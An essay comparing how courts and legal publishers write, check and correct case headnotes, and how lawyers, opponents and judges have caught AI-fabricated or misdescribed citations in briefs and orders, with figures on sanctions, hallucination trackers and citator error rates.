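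Fanticini and Sessa, who coordinate the office's civil and criminal work, set out the current procedure in *Vademecum per lo spoglio e la massimazione* (2023). One magistrate reads the decisions as they come in, selects those that state a principle worth recording, and in civil cases notes the page or paragraph where the principle appears. Another studies each selected decision and writes the *massima*, or headnote. A reviser then goes over the draft, and the office's directors and coordinators verify it before it enters the court's database.

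The magistrate who writes the *massima* can depart from the first magistrate's view of the case by choosing a different principle or proposing no *massima* at all, as long as she explains why in a note to the reviser. The presiding judge of a panel may suggest that a decision deserves a *massima*, but the office decides independently. If the writer in a criminal case rejects the judge's suggestion after the first magistrate had accepted it, she records her reasons, the reviser comments on them, and the deputy director or coordinator assesses the proposal. ICLR describes no comparable process for disagreements among its proofreaders.

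Fanticini and Sessa also say that a *massima* must state the principle on which the court based its decision, so the writer must leave out side remarks and anything that merely repeats a statute or defines a term. If the court tied its ruling closely to the facts, the *massima* must include those facts. These rules would have stopped both of Davis's famous headnotes, because Waite's remark was not the basis of any decision, and the sentence in *Hawley* would have had to mention that the government never issued a patent on the fraudulent purchase.

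Applying the rules is harder. Di Iasi, a judge of the court, complains that some colleagues write judgments like treatises, full of digressions. The magistrate writing the *massima* cannot always tell when a remark had no bearing on the result, so some of these remarks enter the database as law. The judge who made the remark could quickly clarify whether it mattered, but Fanticini and Sessa describe no step at which that judge approves the draft. Di Iasi also warns that an error or omission in a *massima* can influence later rulings, regardless of what the decision held.

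Italian lawyers have a similar complaint. Massari's *Quali criteri per la selezione delle sentenze da massimare?* summarises a discussion between criminal defence lawyers and the office's director. In a paper from the same event, Daniele Vicoli, a professor at the University of Bologna, argues that official *massime* are often too general to guide later cases. He writes that the decision is the precedent in theory, but in practice judges take their direction from the *massima*. They may apply it to a case that only looks similar, or ignore it in one where it fits. The office has tried adding a short account of the facts in brackets, but Vicoli thinks this often fails to clarify the principle. He does not count the bad *massime*, and defence lawyers may notice broad rules mainly when these hurt their clients. But he and Di Iasi agree on the main point, that judges can end up following the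 *massima* instead of the decision.

The office is also not fully separate from the panels. Salari (2020), in *L'ufficio del massimario tra mito e leggenda*, notes that some of its magistrates, known as study assistants, help the panels by drafting decisions. Since 2016, others have been able to sit as judges of the court for up to three years. Di Iasi welcomes this because magistrates who have sat on a panel understand better how panels reason. She is probably right, but an editor who works alongside the judges may also start to read their decisions as generously as they do.

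West, the American publisher behind Westlaw, employs lawyers as editors. Its collection holds about 28 million headnotes. Much of the public information about the editors' work comes from a copyright suit that West's owner, Thomson Reuters, brought against Ross Intelligence, which used West headnotes to train a legal search engine. According to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*, Ross told the court that West trains its editors to depart from the judge's language as little as possible.

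At the Third Circuit argument in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), one of the judges tested this claim on an example from Ross's own brief. The editor had taken three sentences out of a paragraph, removed the citations and condensed what was left into a headnote. The judge thought this went beyond copying, since the editor had decided what was important. Thomson Reuters's lawyer agreed, and added that different people would probably write different headnotes for the same case. Ross wanted the headnotes to look like copies and Thomson Reuters wanted them to look creative, so neither had any reason to explain who checks an editor's headnote or how West corrects a bad one.

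If Ross is right about West's training, West and the Massimario have opposite ideas of how to stay faithful to a decision. Fanticini and Sessa tell their colleagues not to copy the court's principle, even when it is stated explicitly, but to simplify it or make it more precise by adding something from elsewhere in the decision. Di Iasi explains that a *massima* has to state its own limits because it doesn't have the rest of the judgment around it to show them, as a sentence in the judgment does.

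*Hawley* supports Di Iasi, although copying prevents an editor from inventing or garbling a rule. If Davis had copied the remark about early buyers that Harlan quoted, every word of the headnote would have been accurate, but the government's lawyers could still have misread it in much the same way.

Rewriting can also lead lawyers to misquote decisions. Di Iasi observes that they often put a principle in quotation marks and cite the decision for it, when the words come from the *massima* and appear nowhere in the decision. A reader who looked up the quotation would not find it, and would have to work out whether the lawyer had invented the rule or copied it from the *massima*.

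### Choosing which decisions to summarise

ICLR can use three proofreaders and a judge's proof because it reports so few cases. Brendan Wright writes in *Counsel* magazine that it selects 700 to 800 judgments a year from the thousands that the higher courts and tribunals give. It has about 25 reporters, all barristers or solicitors, who average more than fifteen years' reporting experience. That is roughly 30 reports a year each.

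The reporter first decides whether a case is worth reporting. A team manager, who is also an editor, reviews the decision, and the editor of the series settles doubtful cases. Under Lindley's criteria, reporters include cases that introduce a new rule, change an old one, settle a doubtful question or are "peculiarly instructive", and they leave out repetitions and cases that passed without real discussion. Under the ICLR style book, if ICLR has reported a case, it always reports the appeal in the same series, even when the appeal is of no interest in itself. A lawyer who relies on the first report therefore has a better chance of learning how the appeal was decided.

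Summarising only selected decisions reduces the editing but not the reading. ICLR's reporters read hundreds of judgments a year, many more than they report, and the Massimario's magistrates read nearly everything the court's ordinary sections decide before choosing what to summarise. Vicoli estimates that only about 15 percent of the court's decisions receive an official *massima*. If an AI company copied this arrangement, someone would have to read the agents' records to find out which ones mattered before checking a few summaries with great care, and the summaries were supposed to make that reading unnecessary.

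Selection is a problem for readers who need one of the cases left out. ICLR's website has about 150,000 transcripts of unreported cases, and anyone can suggest a case for reporting. Italian lawyers have a harder time. Guglielmo Starace, a lawyer who spoke at the same event as Vicoli, complained that the court's public website held some 280,000 judgments but offered little more than a search by number. Commercial databases cover more decisions than the official collection of *massime*, but a judge who finds a decision there without an official *massima* has to work out the principle alone.

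Richman and Reynolds describe a much more selective system in Ohio, where appeals courts decided 5,536 cases with an opinion in 1979 but only 157 of those opinions, about one in 35, appeared in print. The rest were hard for outsiders to find. Critics feared that judges would contradict one another without knowing it, and that some lawyers would know of hidden precedents while others did not. Supporters replied that judges save time when they do not have to write for publication. Richman and Reynolds found this plausible but noted that nobody had verified it. Leaving an opinion out of print is more serious than leaving it without a headnote, but in both cases some lawyers may know of a precedent that others miss.

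The table compares the six procedures.

| | Who writes | Who checks | Independence from the judge | Legal force | Route for correction | Share of decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Reporter of Decisions | Chambers of the opinion's author | The writer is separate, the approver is not | None | Formal errors before the print edition, none for the substance of an old syllabus | Every decision in the official reports |
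| England (ICLR) | Law reporter | At least two editors, then usually the judge | The reporter and editors are separate | None, a guide to the judgment | The judge's proof, with no later route described | 700 to 800 of several thousand a year |
| Italy | Massimario magistrate | A reviser, then directors and coordinators | Separate from the panel, with some exchange of staff | None formally, but judges often follow it | None described after publication | About 15 percent |
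| Ohio Supreme Court | Judge who delivers the opinion | A majority of the court | None | Part of the opinion's statement of the law | None in the reporting rules | Only opinions given a syllabus |
| Brazil | The court | Nobody named in the drafting guide | None | Not an essential part of a judgment | None in the drafting guide | Not stated |
| West | Lawyers employed as editors | Not described in the lawsuit | A private publisher | None | Not described in the lawsuit | Not stated, about 28 million headnotes in all |

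Only the American and English procedures have someone other than a judge write the headnote and the judge approve it, and both cover few cases. West has by far the largest collection, and its checks are the hardest to find out about. It may well have good ones, since its business depends on lawyers trusting it, but customers can't verify this.

### Warnings and corrections after printing

None of these institutions describes a regular procedure for correcting a summary that misreads its source. The US Supreme Court comes closest, but it invites readers to report only formal errors. A complaint about substance reaches chambers only if the Reporter is willing to take it there.

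Instead the Court has its standing disclaimer, which settles who is to blame if a lawyer relies on a bad syllabus. It also gives the lawyer's opponent an easy reply, much as Brewer gave the Detroit company. But the disclaimer doesn't correct any errors, and because it is the same on every syllabus, readers can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. Cornell's figures suggest that most people who read a syllabus on its website read no further, with or without the warning. A standing notice that AI summaries may contain mistakes would have the same weakness. The engineer would see it even above accurate summaries and would soon stop noticing it.

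Italy's database does more to keep old headnotes up to date. When magistrates add a *massima*, they label earlier ones on the same question as conforming, contrary or merely related. If two contradict each other, they normally write a note comparing the principles. Lawyers can therefore see when the court has changed its position, and judges learn that their colleagues disagree.

However, the labels are a poor way to find a *massima* that was wrong from the start. Fanticini and Sessa tell magistrates to compare the principle in the new *massima* with the principle in the old one, not with the old decision. Suppose an early *massima* states a rule too broadly and a later panel adopts the broad version. The magistrate will correctly label the two as conforming, which will make the first one look more reliable. In civil cases she normally cites only the latest conforming *massima*, which stands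 for the whole chain behind it, so a lawyer looking for the original mistake would have to follow the chain back one *massima* at a time and then read the first decision. The weakness of Field's list of precedents on corporations was hard to see in much the same way.

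## Checks on the lawyers and judges who use the summary

Publishers rarely correct printed headnotes, so readers have to protect themselves. A lawyer has a duty to read a case before she cites it. Her opponent or the judge's clerks may look up the citation, and the court may punish her if she hasn't read the case. The profession developed these checks to catch human carelessness. Since 2023, lawyers and courts have also applied them to legal research and whole briefs produced by AI systems, and the resulting court decisions show in some detail how well each check works.

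### Reading a case before citing it

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal said that the lawyer responsible for a document must have "personally read and verified" every citation in it, whether the citation came from an AI tool or anywhere else. She must check both that the case exists and that it supports her point.

Judges enforce this duty under Rule 11 in civil cases in the US federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. If she has not made that inquiry or her claims lack that support, the judge can impose a penalty large enough to deter her and others from doing the same. An opponent who wants a penalty must first give her 21 days to withdraw the brief, but a judge can act without waiting. Her firm normally shares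 responsibility for the violation.

English courts also regulate how lawyers cite cases. A 2001 practice direction from Lord Woolf, then Lord Chief Justice, requires advocates to state the proposition that each case supports and identify the parts of the judgment that support it. A second direction, in 2012, told advocates to cite a case from the official *Law Reports* if it appears there. The judge has normally approved that version.

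A lawyer citing the vaccine case under these rules would write that a carrier is liable if a business customer told it in writing to keep the goods cold, and give the paragraph number. Her opponent could check this in a minute or two. But a pinpoint citation leads the reader to the passage the lawyer chose. The government's lawyers in *Detroit Timber* could have cited a page of *Hawley* that seemed to support Davis's headnote, but the fact that undermined it was elsewhere in the case.

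Nobody checks whether lawyers read the opinions they cite, and many seem not to. Alsbrook, in *Untangling Unreliable Citations*, writes that copying and pasting citations had become accepted practice before AI tools arrived. One of her examples is "(cleaned up)", a note that the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed in 2017 for quotations cluttered by repeated requoting. Writers add it to show that they have removed things such as brackets, internal quotation marks and footnote numbers without changing the substance. Alsbrook complains that some writers now use it to alter the substance or to hide where the words came from. Readers can't tell from the note alone which kind of change the writer made.

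In her main example, a federal rule requires a party to describe the topics with "reasonable particularity" before questioning a company's representative under oath. One Kansas judge used the phrase "painstaking specificity" instead. Other courts repeated it without checking the original sources, and it became a stricter standard that companies could use against their opponents. Judges in Kansas now disagree about what the rule requires.

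Alsbrook's remedy is to read the case, then the case it cites, and so on. This would have exposed the weakness of Field's list of precedents on corporate personhood. It is also a lot of work, and Alsbrook admits that most of the time it will hopefully turn up nothing. A busy lawyer can easily give up a check that nearly always finds no errors. The engineer reviewing agents' work would face the same temptation after opening fifty records and finding that every summary was accurate.

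### Opponents and clerks

An opponent has a better reason to check citations. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over a change in a military health programme's medication coverage, the plaintiff told the court that a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented several cases. The court checked and found that he was right. An opponent may also be paid for finding such errors. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case.

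The opposing lawyers in *Noland* did much worse. Of the 23 case quotations in the appellant's opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The opposing lawyers did not tell the court, and seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation. They won the appeal anyway, and may have missed the fabrications because a lawyer who can answer a weak argument on its merits has little need to read every case behind it.

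The court refused to make the offending lawyer pay the opposing lawyers, partly because they had not alerted it to the fake citations. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) describes this as perhaps the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. The blogger Currier quotes a June 2026 *ABA Journal* report that other courts had since admonished several lawyers for failing to report fakes, and that in at least two cases judges had denied them fees or other relief. These decisions give lawyers a stronger incentive to check their opponents' citations, but they also suggest that many had not been doing so.

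The opponent's check also assumes that at least one side has read the cases. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a dispute because each had relied on AI. Two lawyers using similar tools may make different mistakes, but if neither has read the cases, neither is well placed to notice the other's.

If the opponent misses an error, the judge's clerks may still find it. In the United States, clerks are mostly recent law graduates who read the briefs, look up the authorities and help draft the decision. They have no stake in the result, and unlike an opponent, they need to know whether the cited law is real even when the argument looks weak. But their time is limited, and checking a brief full of false citations takes much of it. The *Noland* court complained of the "excessive time" it had spent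 looking for authorities that did not exist and then researching the issues without the appellant's help.

### The certiorari pool

At the US Supreme Court, clerks also write summaries that the Justices depend on. A party who wants the Court to hear a case must usually file a petition for certiorari, which asks for permission to appeal. The Court receives several thousand petitions a year and grants fewer than a hundred. At least four Justices must vote to grant one.

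In 1972, at Justice Lewis Powell's suggestion, five Justices began to pool their clerks for this work. The pool divides the petitions between the participating chambers. One clerk reads each petition and the response to it, then writes a memo with the facts, the lower court's ruling, the arguments and a recommendation. All the participating Justices receive the same memo. Justice John Paul Stevens never joined the pool, Justice Samuel Alito left it in 2008, and Justice Neil Gorsuch stayed out when he arrived in 2017. Their clerks reviewed the petitions separately.

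The pool lets one clerk's misreading affect most of the votes. For years Stevens was the only Justice outside it, so a single memo went to the other eight. Stevens also objected that a young clerk takes a risk by telling several Justices to hear a case, while recommending a denial is safer. He thought this helped explain why the Court was hearing fewer cases.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, one of the original five, defended the arrangement. Most petitions plainly do not meet the Court's standards, and he saw no need to go beyond the memo for those. Justices can have their own clerks review the pool's memo and can always ask for the petition, which Ginsburg said they did when in doubt. An important legal question will probably come up again before long in another petition. Stevens's explanation for the smaller caseload is doubtful because the Court was still hearing about 150 cases a year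 in the mid-1980s, more than a decade after the pool began, and in 1988 Congress abolished most of the appeals the Court had been required to hear.

Rehnquist's defence works best for petitions that any competent reader would reject. It is weaker for a petition that looks hopeless only because the memo left something out, since the Justice would have no doubts to make him read the petition itself. The Court is also much more likely to discover that a memo made a case look too strong than that it made one look too weak. If the Court agrees to hear a poor case because of a memo, both sides file full briefs, and the Justices can dismiss the case when they see the problem. If a memo makes a good case look poor, the Court normally denies the petition without giving reasons. The parties never see the memo, so they can't point out its mistakes.

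The Justices outside the pool provide some protection against this. Any Justice can put a petition on the list for discussion, so those outside the pool can alert the others to a point the memo missed. The Court has not published any count of how often this happens. This also takes a lot of work, because the chambers of each Justice outside the pool have to go through thousands of petitions that the pool has already covered.

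### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made AI-written briefs notorious. A passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their response to an airline's motion to dismiss his injury claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

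An invented case is easy to expose once someone looks for it. The opponent searches a database for the name and finds nothing. This search requires no understanding of the law, so a computer can run it for every citation in a brief. It failed in *Mata* only in that the lawyers who filed the brief had not run it themselves.

Real cases with false descriptions are much harder to deal with. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a man who had pleaded guilty to drug offences appealed against an increase in his sentence for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer, who had practised for 40 years without a disciplinary finding, had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool on Westlaw. The tool drafted a brief, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to it. He repeated the process for the reply brief.

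The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They read the authorities it cited and found that all were genuine, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *Washington*, although the court had upheld it. The brief also relied on *Anthony*, in which the court had rejected an increase because of how the trial judge had counted the participants. It claimed there was no evidence that the defendant in that case had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he did.

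A search for each case name would have found nothing wrong with this brief. Software that matched quotations word for word against their sources would have caught the three false ones. But someone had to read *Washington* to discover that the result was the opposite of what the brief claimed, and had to understand *Anthony* to see that it was irrelevant. The opinion does not mention any warning from the government's lawyers, so the court appears to have done this reading itself.

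*Farris* is not unusual. Three weeks earlier, the same court had penalised two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an opinion by Judge Bush (2026). According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), one of their briefs cited a Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Alvarez*, as holding that the First Amendment does not protect knowing falsehoods. The main opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected. In *Noland*, the lawyer supported a point about repeated motions for summary judgment with a case that never mentions summary judgment.

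Lawyers made mistakes like these long before AI, as the government's lawyers did in *Detroit Timber*. But Davis's headnote had some basis in Harlan's opinion, whereas a model can attach a plausible rule to a case on a different subject. A careful reader should find the modern errors easier to recognise if she opens the case.

Checking only for what a computer can find may make a brief look more trustworthy than it is. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal rules. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A quotation checker would have passed the new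 version, which no longer contained any false quotations, but the defendants read it and complained again.

The lawyer's firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in the ethics of using it. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, but he left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not recheck them before filing. The judge treated the firm's precautions as exceptional circumstances and did not hold it jointly responsible under Delaware's version of Rule 11. That was fair to the firm, but the policy evidently did not get anyone to read the cases.

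Some courts now require filers to verify the authorities they cite. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 court rule under which filers must confirm that the legal authorities in a document "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can check that an authority exists by searching a database. To check that it is accurately cited, she has to read it, which was already her duty, and nobody else can see whether she has done so.

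### Errors in a court's own order

In the cases described so far, the court or an opponent noticed the false citations before the court relied on them. In Georgia, however, a trial judge signed an order containing two invented cases. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, explains how they probably got there. A woman had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before the case went ahead without her. The husband's lawyer cited the two cases in response. The judge ruled for the husband in an order that relied on the same cases and that the lawyer appears to have prepared.

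American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. This saves time, but the judge may be approving an account of the law written by someone with a strong interest in the result. In this case, the draft looked like a summary of legal research, and apparently nobody at the trial court checked the sources. In that respect, the judge was in much the same position as an engineer who approves an AI agent's own account of its repair.

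On appeal, the wife's lawyer pointed out the invented cases. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Appeals courts normally presume a trial court followed the law when, as here, they have no transcript of the hearing, but the two invented cases were enough to defeat that presumption.

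The system corrected this error, but the wife had to notice it, get the appeals court's permission to appeal, and pay for the appeal. If she had given up, the order would have stood. Another lawyer could then have found the two cases cited in a judge's ruling and trusted them for that reason.

Two federal judges withdrew AI-assisted orders in July 2025. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that, among other mistakes, named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out before the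 usual review.

The clerk's check failed in these cases because the people responsible for checking had used the tools themselves. The parties' lawyers then caught the errors. They had little to gain by accusing a judge of carelessness, apart from their clients' interest in the ruling. Rule 11 and similar penalties for lawyers do not apply to judges, although a judge's reputation can suffer badly.

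Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts an English case from a *Guardian* report. A police officer preparing a statement for a sentencing hearing uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother in the case and asked Microsoft's Copilot for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. Checking citations would not have revealed what the officer had asked for. A judge would have needed the transcript, which no legal database contains, to check whether the statement was faithful to the mother's account.

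### Whether penalties have slowed the filings

The penalties for individual lawyers have mostly been modest.

| Case | Who found the errors | Consequences for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Opposing lawyers and the court | A $5,000 penalty shared by two lawyers and their firm, and letters to the client and the judges whose names they had misused |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) | The opponent, on appeal | $2,500, the most that the court's rules allow |
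| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) | The court | $10,000 and a report to the state bar |
| *United States v. Farris* (2026) | The court | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case and a referral for possible discipline |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | The opponent, twice | $2,500 |

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. Farris had no part in the misconduct, but he had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

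Courts also tend to punish dishonesty about the error more heavily than the original failure to read. The judge in *Mata* found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept defending their invented cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with unsupported quotations and assertions. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This is a sensible way to encourage quick corrections, but it also means lawyers can skip the reading with little risk of a heavy penalty, as long as they admit the error as soon as someone notices.

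The main source of figures is a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than briefly and found or implied that a party had relied on material that an AI had made up. He leaves out cases where this was only alleged, with some exceptions that he describes as judgment calls. The database doesn't try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

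Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. It listed 2,334 by that November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Many of these cases did not end with a lawyer being punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries in October and found that 885 of the 1,492 American cases involved people representing themselves. Lawyers appeared in 587, and 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. Where there was a payment, the median was $3,000, though this mixes penalties with awards of legal fees.

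British lists have different rules for which cases to include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 entries by late October, including suspected and disputed cases. Lee provisionally attributed 64 percent to people without lawyers and 18 percent to lawyers or their firms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which shared its findings with the *Guardian*, used only published judgments and counted at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, by the blogger guestposter (2026), quotes a report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer.

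At first, penalties did not stop the growth in false citations. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found a strong upward trend from May 2023 to mid-December 2025, and called the rise in 2025 an explosion. By then, *Mata* had been famous for two years. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But lawyers' use of AI was also growing, and there might have been more false citations without the penalties.

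Charlotin's totals have fallen recently. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some of the decline may disappear as he adds cases discovered late. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, but he had recorded only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to belong to earlier quarters. That is too few to explain the entire decline so far.

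Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Gubailovsky, in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study that supports him, in which the newest models almost never invented references. Fear of penalties may also have helped. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate the two explanations, because better models should reduce errors in both groups, while the threat of professional discipline should affect only the lawyers. Researchers could also check whether invented cases have fallen faster than misdescribed ones, since the Stanford finding is about invented references.

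Even a complete breakdown would cover only the errors that someone caught. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, gives formulas for the errors that institutions see and those they miss. If *V* is the number of documents, *p* the probability that a document contains an error, and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects the error, institutions see *V* × *p* × *d* errors and miss *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

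Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 5 percent contain a serious error, and opponents and judges catch half of these. They find 250 bad briefs and miss 250. The next year lawyers file 20,000 briefs, and better tools have cut the error rate to 4 percent. But the remaining errors are mostly misdescribed cases, and opponents and judges catch only a quarter. They find 200 bad briefs and miss 600. The published count of bad briefs has fallen by a fifth, although the number that went undetected has more than doubled.

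These numbers are made up, and the true detection rate could have risen instead. Judges now know what to look for, and some opponents know they may lose their fees if they don't look. More checking would push the published count up even if lawyers were making fewer mistakes. To find out how often lawyers make mistakes, someone would have to take a random sample of briefs, including many that nobody had challenged, and read the cases they cite.

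## Measured error rates in legal summaries and citators

Most published studies of errors in legal summaries and citators use small samples because reading judgments is slow. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Some count headnotes that misstate the decision, while others count warning labels that are too mild or searches that miss relevant cases. Reported error rates range from about 6 percent to more than two thirds, and differences in method probably explain much of that range.

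### Labels in citators

Citators are the easiest part of the system to test, because several companies label the same cases and a librarian who subscribes to all of them can compare the results. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which advertises a rival citator but quotes Hellyer at length, describes his sample. He started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published in January 1984, and collected the later opinions that at least one citator had labelled as negative for one of them. A negative opinion may overrule the earlier decision, criticise it, or distinguish it, which means finding the new case too different for the old rule to apply.

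This gave Hellyer 357 pairs, each with an earlier decision and a later opinion. He read the later opinions and judged how each treated the earlier decision. He counted an error when a citator missed a negative treatment or labelled it as the wrong kind. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative pairs, and BCite more than two thirds.

The citators often contradicted one another, which readers can see without relying on Hellyer's judgement. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, reports that all three agreed there was negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 pairs, and agreed on the kind of treatment in about 11 percent. Hellyer concluded that a lawyer's results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using".

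The agreement figures make the citators look worse than they are. BCite missed so much that three-way agreement was bound to be rare. Hellyer looked only at pairs that at least one citator had flagged, so he left out the opinions that all three had rightly treated as harmless. Some disagreements also have no correct answer. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused his data and kept 329 pairs after removing those he had marked as open to reasonable disagreement. They could obtain the later opinion for 239 of these, and a citator had raised a false alarm in 10.

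The errors also differ in how much they matter. When a citator missed a treatment, the later opinion was typically unpublished, which is less of a problem for lawyers. Wrong labels were more worrying. The US Supreme Court had overruled four decisions in the data. Every citator mislabelled at least one of these overrulings, and one citator mislabelled three. A lawyer who saw "distinguished by" next to the Supreme Court's opinion would think her case was still good law.

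Hellyer traced how wrong labels of this kind led to further wrong labels. Suppose a higher court overrules the vaccine case, but an editor records it as merely distinguished. Another court later mentions in passing that the case is no longer law. An editor who checks this remark against the existing label may decide the court was only noting a difference in the facts, and label the new opinion "distinguished by" as well. The lawyer with the overheated orchids would then see two mild labels that seemed to confirm each other.

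Hellyer showed his results to the three companies before publishing them, and printed and answered some of their objections, which makes the study more credible. But he was the only judge of the labels, the decisions he studied came from one court in one month, and the companies have had eight years to improve their products.

Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, took 116 cases that had a yellow warning flag in KeyCite and found 31 where Shepard's and KeyCite pointed to the same later opinion as the most damaging. The two services used the same or nearly the same words in 14 of them, so he read the other 17 to see which service's description was right. Shepard's was right in 11 and KeyCite in 9, and both were wrong in 2.

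Those results imply error rates of 35 and 47 percent, but Kirschenfeld had selected cases where the services disagreed. If both were right in the 14 cases he set aside, the rates for all 31 would be 19 and 26 percent. In a separate sample of 19 cases, he found Shepard's label accurate in 14. His method may also have put KeyCite at a disadvantage, because Westlaw did not define its labels and he had to write the definitions himself. He accepts that his samples are too small to show which service is better.

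In one of his examples, a court listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* among several cases that had allowed a certain kind of claim for legal fees, then noted that the Supreme Court had since rejected such claims. Shepard's labeled the case "questioned by", which it defines to include cases that a higher court has undermined. KeyCite labeled it "disagreed with by", as if one court had only expressed a different opinion.

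The companies publish their own comparisons. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) covers the first 1,000 cases that both databases returned for a search on the admissibility of evidence. Shepard's put a symbol on 98.7 percent of them, while KeyCite left 77.3 percent without a flag. Most of the difference comes from Shepard's blue and green symbols, which mark discussion and approval and have no KeyCite equivalent. LexisNexis presents the difference as an advantage for Shepard's, but nobody read the opinions to check whether the symbols were right. The company also says that the two services identify bad law at nearly identical rates, since Shepard's gave 26 cases a red symbol and KeyCite gave 24 a red flag, but the totals do not establish that these were the same cases. Filevine claims that its own tests confirm the faults in both older services but gives no figures.

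AI models have had similar trouble with this task, though the published tests used models that are now old. Demir and Canbaz gave four models the passage in which a later court discussed an earlier decision and asked them to choose a label. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad categories, at 79.1 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored highest with sixteen narrow ones, at 67.7 percent. A citator's editors have a harder job, because they must first find the passage. Even when given the passage, Gemini recognised only 21 of the 30 pairs of decisions in which the earlier one had lost its force.

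*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gave models the whole opinion and asked them to name every case that the court had overruled. The best model succeeded in 173 of 236 opinions. Models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases, or picked one that the court had merely mentioned. One model named a case that did not appear in the opinion. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), several models rejected valid citations because the cited case appeared in a passage that criticised or distinguished another case.

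### Rival headnotes for the same case

West and LexisNexis both write headnotes for the same decisions, so a researcher can compare the other cases that each publisher's headnotes lead to. Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian, has done this several times. According to the Gallagher Law Library (2010), the Lexis headnotes in her first study always led to some relevant cases that West's did not. Each citator also listed many cases on a point of law that the other left out, even where the two headnotes were similar.

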